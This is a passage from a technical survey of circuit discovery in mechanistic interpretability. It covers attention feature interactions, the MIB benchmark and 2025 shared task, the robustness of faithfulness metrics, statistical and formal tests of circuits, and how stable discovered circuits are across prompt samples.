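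Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. A head's queries and keys are both linear in the residual stream, apart from normalisation. If the stream contains features q₁ and q₂ at the query's position and k₁ and k₂ at the key's, the attention score splits into four terms:

(q₁ + q₂)ᵀW(k₁ + k₂) = q₁ᵀWk₁ + q₁ᵀWk₂ + q₂ᵀWk₁ + q₂ᵀWk₂.

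W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each feature-pair term measures how much that pair raises or lowers the attention score, and other terms account for biases and reconstruction errors. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers list the largest terms first.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, part of the score came from features for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features at "Sally", but only where certain heads used them to compute attention. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features that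 mark a correct answer, and perturbing those features supported this account.

These terms explain a score but not the whole attention pattern, because the softmax makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores at all positions. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the scores at other positions, and researchers still have to find such effects by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead uses contrasts in the data to find small subspaces where queries and keys align to produce high scores.

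Adding attention to the graph also makes it less exact. Two transcoder features several layers apart can interact through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues use SAE features in the residual stream of every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. But these edges also pass through the original nonlinear MLPs, so the gradient is again only a local estimate.

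## Scoring whole circuits on shared benchmarks and changed prompts

Because a circuit test replaces everything outside the circuit at once, even perfectly accurate scores for single components can select a poor circuit.

This happens in the small network with x at 0. Giving f₁ the counterfactual value of x raises h only to 1, which doesn't change the output, so exact patching gives that edge a score of zero. If a circuit leaves out only the edge from f₀ to f₁, h rises to 2 and f₁ outputs −2. If it leaves out both edges, h rises to 3 and f₁ outputs −4, so also leaving out the edge that scored zero doubles the damage.

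### A benchmark for whole circuits

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests circuits from different methods on the same models and prompts. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the tasks are:

- Indirect object identification, with all four models.
- Adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, with Llama only.
- Multiple-choice questions about colours, with every model except GPT-2 small. The prompt contains the answer, as in "A box is brown. What color is a box?", so the model only has to choose the right letter.
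- Multiple-choice school science questions, with Gemma and Llama on an easy set and Llama alone on a harder one.

Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual, and the organisers score submissions on a private test set. Faithfulness is the scaled logit difference described earlier, with 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full model. Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and the benchmark calculates two scores from the curve of faithfulness against the share of edges. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that strongly favour the right answer. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so any departure from the full model increases it, and 0 is best. If faithfulness were 0.8 over half of the range and 1.2 over the other half, the ratio would be 1, the same as for a perfect match, but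 the distance would be 0.2.

Both scores depend little on small circuits, because circuits with up to 10% of the edges cover only a tenth of the horizontal axis. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 2% and everything from 5% upwards, its distance would be only about 0.035, close to the best scores on the benchmark. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 640 edges, three times as many as ACDC needed for a fairly faithful indirect object circuit. A good distance therefore doesn't show that a method can find circuits small enough for a person to study.

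### Exact patching, gradients and learned masks

*MIB* also includes a transformer with six layers of four heads, trained to solve the indirect object task through a circuit specified in advance. Because the circuit's edges are known, *MIB* can score how well each method ranks them above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

The comparison includes uniform gradient sampling, a learned mask from Li and Janson's paper on optimal ablation. It assigns every edge a probability of belonging to the circuit and adjusts all the probabilities together by gradient descent, to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's with as few edges as possible. The first three result columns are distances, so lower is better.

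| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, colours | Planted circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

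Exact edge patching did slightly better than the other methods in GPT-2 small but much worse in Qwen. *MIB* suggests this is because exact patching takes so long that the experimenters used fewer prompts, and because it scores each edge as if the others stayed intact. Ignoring interactions can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient methods also score edges separately and did well, while the mask considers many edges together and still wasn't the best overall. Exact patching also scored only 0.28 on the planted circuit. Using fewer prompts would add noise and move the score towards 0.5, so something more systematic probably went wrong there.

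Across both scores, the inputs version of EAP-IG did best on average. It did worse on the hard science questions in Llama, where its distance was 0.22. Methods that scored edges with average values instead of counterfactual ones generally did worse. For EAP on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, using average values raised the distance from 0.03 to 0.29. The benchmark tests circuits with counterfactual values, so methods that use those values during the search have an advantage.

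#### What the 2025 shared task added

In 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to improve on these results. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their most successful entry averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. On the private test set, its performance ratio for the indirect object task was 2.43 in GPT-2 small and 1.88 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 1.89 and 1.73 for EAP-IG. Arad and colleagues' comparison makes the improvement look larger, especially in Qwen, because it uses the EAP-IG scores that *MIB* gives for its public test set, 1.85 and 1.63. Mondorf and colleagues submitted results for only the two smallest models.

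Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores but chose edges differently. Because an edge's score could be positive on some prompts and negative on others, they resampled the training prompts many times, discarded edges whose sign was unstable, and reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores. On the indirect object task, these changes raised the performance ratio in Llama from 2.04 to 2.39 but made almost no difference in the three smaller models. On colour questions in Llama, they made the result much worse, raising the distance from 0.14 to 0.45.

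The shared task didn't compare how much computation the methods used. Averaging four methods requires running all four, so a researcher with a fixed compute budget may do better to run one of them on more prompts.

### How the test changes the score

A benchmark makes methods comparable by testing circuits in a fixed way, but other reasonable tests can give the same circuit very different scores. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* by retesting the indirect object circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand.

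The faithfulness of 87% from the original test depended on several choices:

- Replacing the edges outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, gave much higher scores. When the researchers also respected the circuit's token positions, which is the closest match to the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%.
- Using values from individual counterfactual prompts, instead of averages over many, lowered the scores.
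- Ignoring token positions, and so replacing more of the model, also lowered them.
- Sentences that mention the repeated name first scored higher than those that mention it second.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the average. The percentages for the separate prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. If the full model's logit difference is close to zero on a prompt, the percentage for that prompt can be enormous, and Miller and colleagues found a few values in the tens of thousands. Such outliers are mostly due to dividing by a small number, not to the circuit itself. But scores also varied widely within the middle half of the prompts, so the circuit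 often matched the model poorly on individual prompts.

The replacement value can change which circuit is correct. One test model, compiled from a program, computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only each token's position. Position is the same in the clean and counterfactual prompts, so swapping in the counterfactual value changes nothing, and the circuit can leave the edge out. Replacing the value with zeros removes the position information, so the edge must be included.

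This also explains ACDC's apparent failure on the compiled model that reverses lists. Conmy and colleagues had searched with counterfactual values but compared the result with a circuit that is correct for zeros. When Miller and colleagues used counterfactual values for both the search and the reference circuit, ACDC and two other methods perfectly recovered the circuits in both compiled models. Zeros are therefore the better choice if the circuit is meant to include whatever makes the model output a name. Values averaged over similar sentences are more suitable for studying only the choice between names.

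### Statistical tests of a circuit

A faithfulness score doesn't indicate how good a circuit needs to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to have the higher task score. The test allows this chance to be between 40% and 60%.
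- **Independence:** With the circuit knocked out, the rest of the model's score should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge that doesn't belong. To estimate how little such an edge matters, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those.

They applied the tests to six known circuits.

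| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction, small transformer | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring, small transformer | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Failing the equivalence test is less damaging than it sounds, because the test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores the size of the difference. It therefore fails a circuit that is always slightly worse than the model but can pass one with large errors in both directions. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence, since it shows only that the data didn't contradict the claim, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

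Shi and colleagues therefore added an easier test that compares each circuit with random ones. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so the hand-found circuits contain edges that matter. They also contain many unnecessary edges, since about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the indirect object circuit's could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

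For both circuits, replacing every edge in the model with counterfactual values did less damage than replacing only the circuit's edges, which also confirms how strongly effects interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found the same pattern in the indirect object heads. The pattern disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zeros instead of counterfactual values, so the damage from removing a circuit is a poor measure of its quality unless we account for the replacement value.

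### The same task with different prompts

All these tests start with a circuit that someone has already found. If another sample of prompts would have produced a different circuit, a good score for either circuit doesn't show that it is the model's only mechanism.

#### Variation from one sample to another

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an average in a survey. They measured every edge's exact effect on each indirect object prompt in GPT-2 small. The effects varied widely between prompts, even though all the prompts came from the same distribution. EAP's approximation errors added to this variation.

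Selecting a circuit can magnify small differences in scores. If a circuit keeps the 200 highest-scoring edges, the 200th is included and the 201st is excluded, even if their scores are almost equal. A slightly different sample can swap their ranks.

Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the circuit search on each new dataset. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 100 edges with 50 in common have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. They also reworded the prompts, drew new datasets and varied the search settings, using three tasks and three models of up to about a billion parameters. EAP and EAP-IG both gave unstable circuits under nearly all of these changes, and no method was consistently more stable than the others. They recommend routinely resampling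 and reporting a measure of stability with every circuit.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) separates the instability of EAP-IG by cause. A modified method, CEAP, substantially reduces the variation between samples from the same distribution. Rewording prompts causes a different kind of variation, because different templates tend to activate different circuits. A larger sample would average out the variation between samples, but mixing templates would only blend their circuits. According to the paper, extreme faithfulness scores on single prompts are largely harmless, since they often come from how the score is defined, as in the percentages with a denominator near zero.

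In Gemma-2-2B, the ranking of edges for addition varies systematically with the lengths of the numbers. Sun, in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and ranked the model's roughly 79,000 edges for each group. The rankings formed about five clusters. Problems with a longer first number were in a different cluster from those with a longer second number, although swapping the numbers doesn't change the sum. Accuracy also differed between groups with the operand lengths swapped, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. The differences in ranking and accuracy may have the same cause, but the correlation doesn't establish that the change in ranking explains the errors.

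#### Different edges, same computation

Circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D, the model sees A B C again and has to produce D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a control that sampled tokens according to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

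The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences may not mean that the models process rare tokens differently, because edges specific to one band also helped on the others. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Swapping internal values between bands also worked, so the values appear interchangeable.

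Redundancy can produce such differences, because when either of two edges is enough, a small change in the tokens can change which one ACDC keeps. Repeated searches within the same band also gave different circuits, which suggests that many of the band-specific edges came from the search itself.

To check that their method could detect different computations, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers that, depending on a cue, either copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. The same procedure detected a difference in both the edges and what they computed. For the copying task, the test could reliably detect an advantage as small as 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it would probably have detected a large difference between bands. It could still have missed differences between token positions or between features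 inside a component.

Scoring can hide such differences. Many implementations keep all the outgoing edges of any component that appears in a circuit, even if the search selected only one of them. This raised circuit accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. The extra edges can make circuits appear more faithful and more alike than the ones the search found.

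Given these results, the different edge rankings across the addition clusters don't prove on their own that Gemma adds in several ways. However, Sun compared the scores of all edges instead of pruned circuits, so an arbitrary choice between redundant edges is a less likely explanation there. Testing each cluster's most important edges on the other clusters, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did between bands, would be a more direct check.

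### Ranking components without a counterfactual

One way to keep a circuit from depending on counterfactual prompts is to avoid using them. *Beyond Patching* introduces Spectral Circuit Analysis, which compares rewordings of the same prompt instead. The method assumes that the model's computation for the task stays much the same across rewordings, while the effects of particular words vary.

1. Write several paraphrases of each prompt. For each one, calculate the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, then average over the paraphrases. With four times as many paraphrases, the noise from wording roughly halves.
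2. Group the weights by layer, with attention heads in one block and MLP matrices in another. Within each block, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the prompts' gradients. The method keeps enough directions to cover 95% of their total squared size.
3. Score each head or MLP matrix as

score = (agreement within the block) × (the unit's share of the block's main directions).

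Agreement is the length of the average gradient across prompts, after each prompt's gradient is scaled to length 1. Two identical gradients give 1, two at right angles give about 0.71, and two opposite ones give 0. A unit's share is adjusted for its number of weights, so a large matrix doesn't rank highly only because of its size.

On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method matched or outperformed EAP and related methods. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, its ten highest-ranked heads were all in the circuit found by hand. The method doesn't identify the edges between these heads, so a researcher would still need path patching or EAP to find them.

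The evaluation still depends on patching. To score a ranking, the experimenters replace the activations of its top components with counterfactual ones and measure how quickly the output departs from the clean output, which requires the paired prompts that the ranking avoids. Like other patching tests, this gives no credit for components that behave the same on both prompts. Finding such components could be an advantage of ranking without counterfactuals, but this evaluation can't confirm it.

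### Guarantees over a range of replacements

However many replacement values a researcher tries, a value in between may still break the circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that proves properties of neural networks to cover a whole range at once. They call a circuit patching-robust if

|circuit's output − full model's output| ≤ δ

for every replacement value that some input in a chosen range could produce. A second guarantee fixes the replacement values and covers a range of clean inputs instead.

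In the small network, a circuit that leaves out f₀ has zero error when x is 0 and the counterfactual input is 1, because the two effects of f₀ cancel. If the counterfactual input is c, replacing f₀ changes y to 2c for c up to 0.5, and to 2 − 2c for c from 0.5 to 1. The error is therefore zero at c = 0 and c = 1 but reaches 1 at c = 0.5. Testing only the two ends of the range would miss this error, but no proof over the whole range can succeed for any δ below 1.

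To prove the property for a larger network, Hadad and colleagues join the full model to a copy of the circuit. The full model runs on an input from the chosen range and supplies the replacement values, while the copy runs on the clean input. A verifier then calculates limits on how far the copy's output can move from the original. These limits can be looser than the true ones, so a failed proof doesn't always mean the circuit is bad.

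They also distinguish several meanings of a minimal circuit. Suppose a model outputs the exclusive-or of its components' outputs, so that two identical components cancel. If one component alone gives the right answer, a circuit that adds two identical components to it also works. Removing any single component breaks this larger circuit, but removing the identical pair doesn't. The larger circuit would therefore pass tests that remove one edge at a time, including the minimality test of Shi and colleagues.

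Stronger guarantees take more proofs. A single greedy pass needs one proof per component or edge. Repeating the pass until no single component or edge can be removed can take a number of proofs that grows with the square of the total. For the roughly 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small, one pass would take about 32,000 proofs and the repeated version up to about a billion. A binary search would take about 15, but it guarantees only that the circuit contains at least one edge that can't be removed.

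Hadad and colleagues tested vision models that are standard in verification research, not language models. Their circuits kept their guarantees across the chosen ranges, while tiny input changes could break circuits found by testing samples. Applying the method to text would also require a suitable range. Most points near a token's embedding correspond to no token, so a proof could fail because of inputs the language model would never receive.
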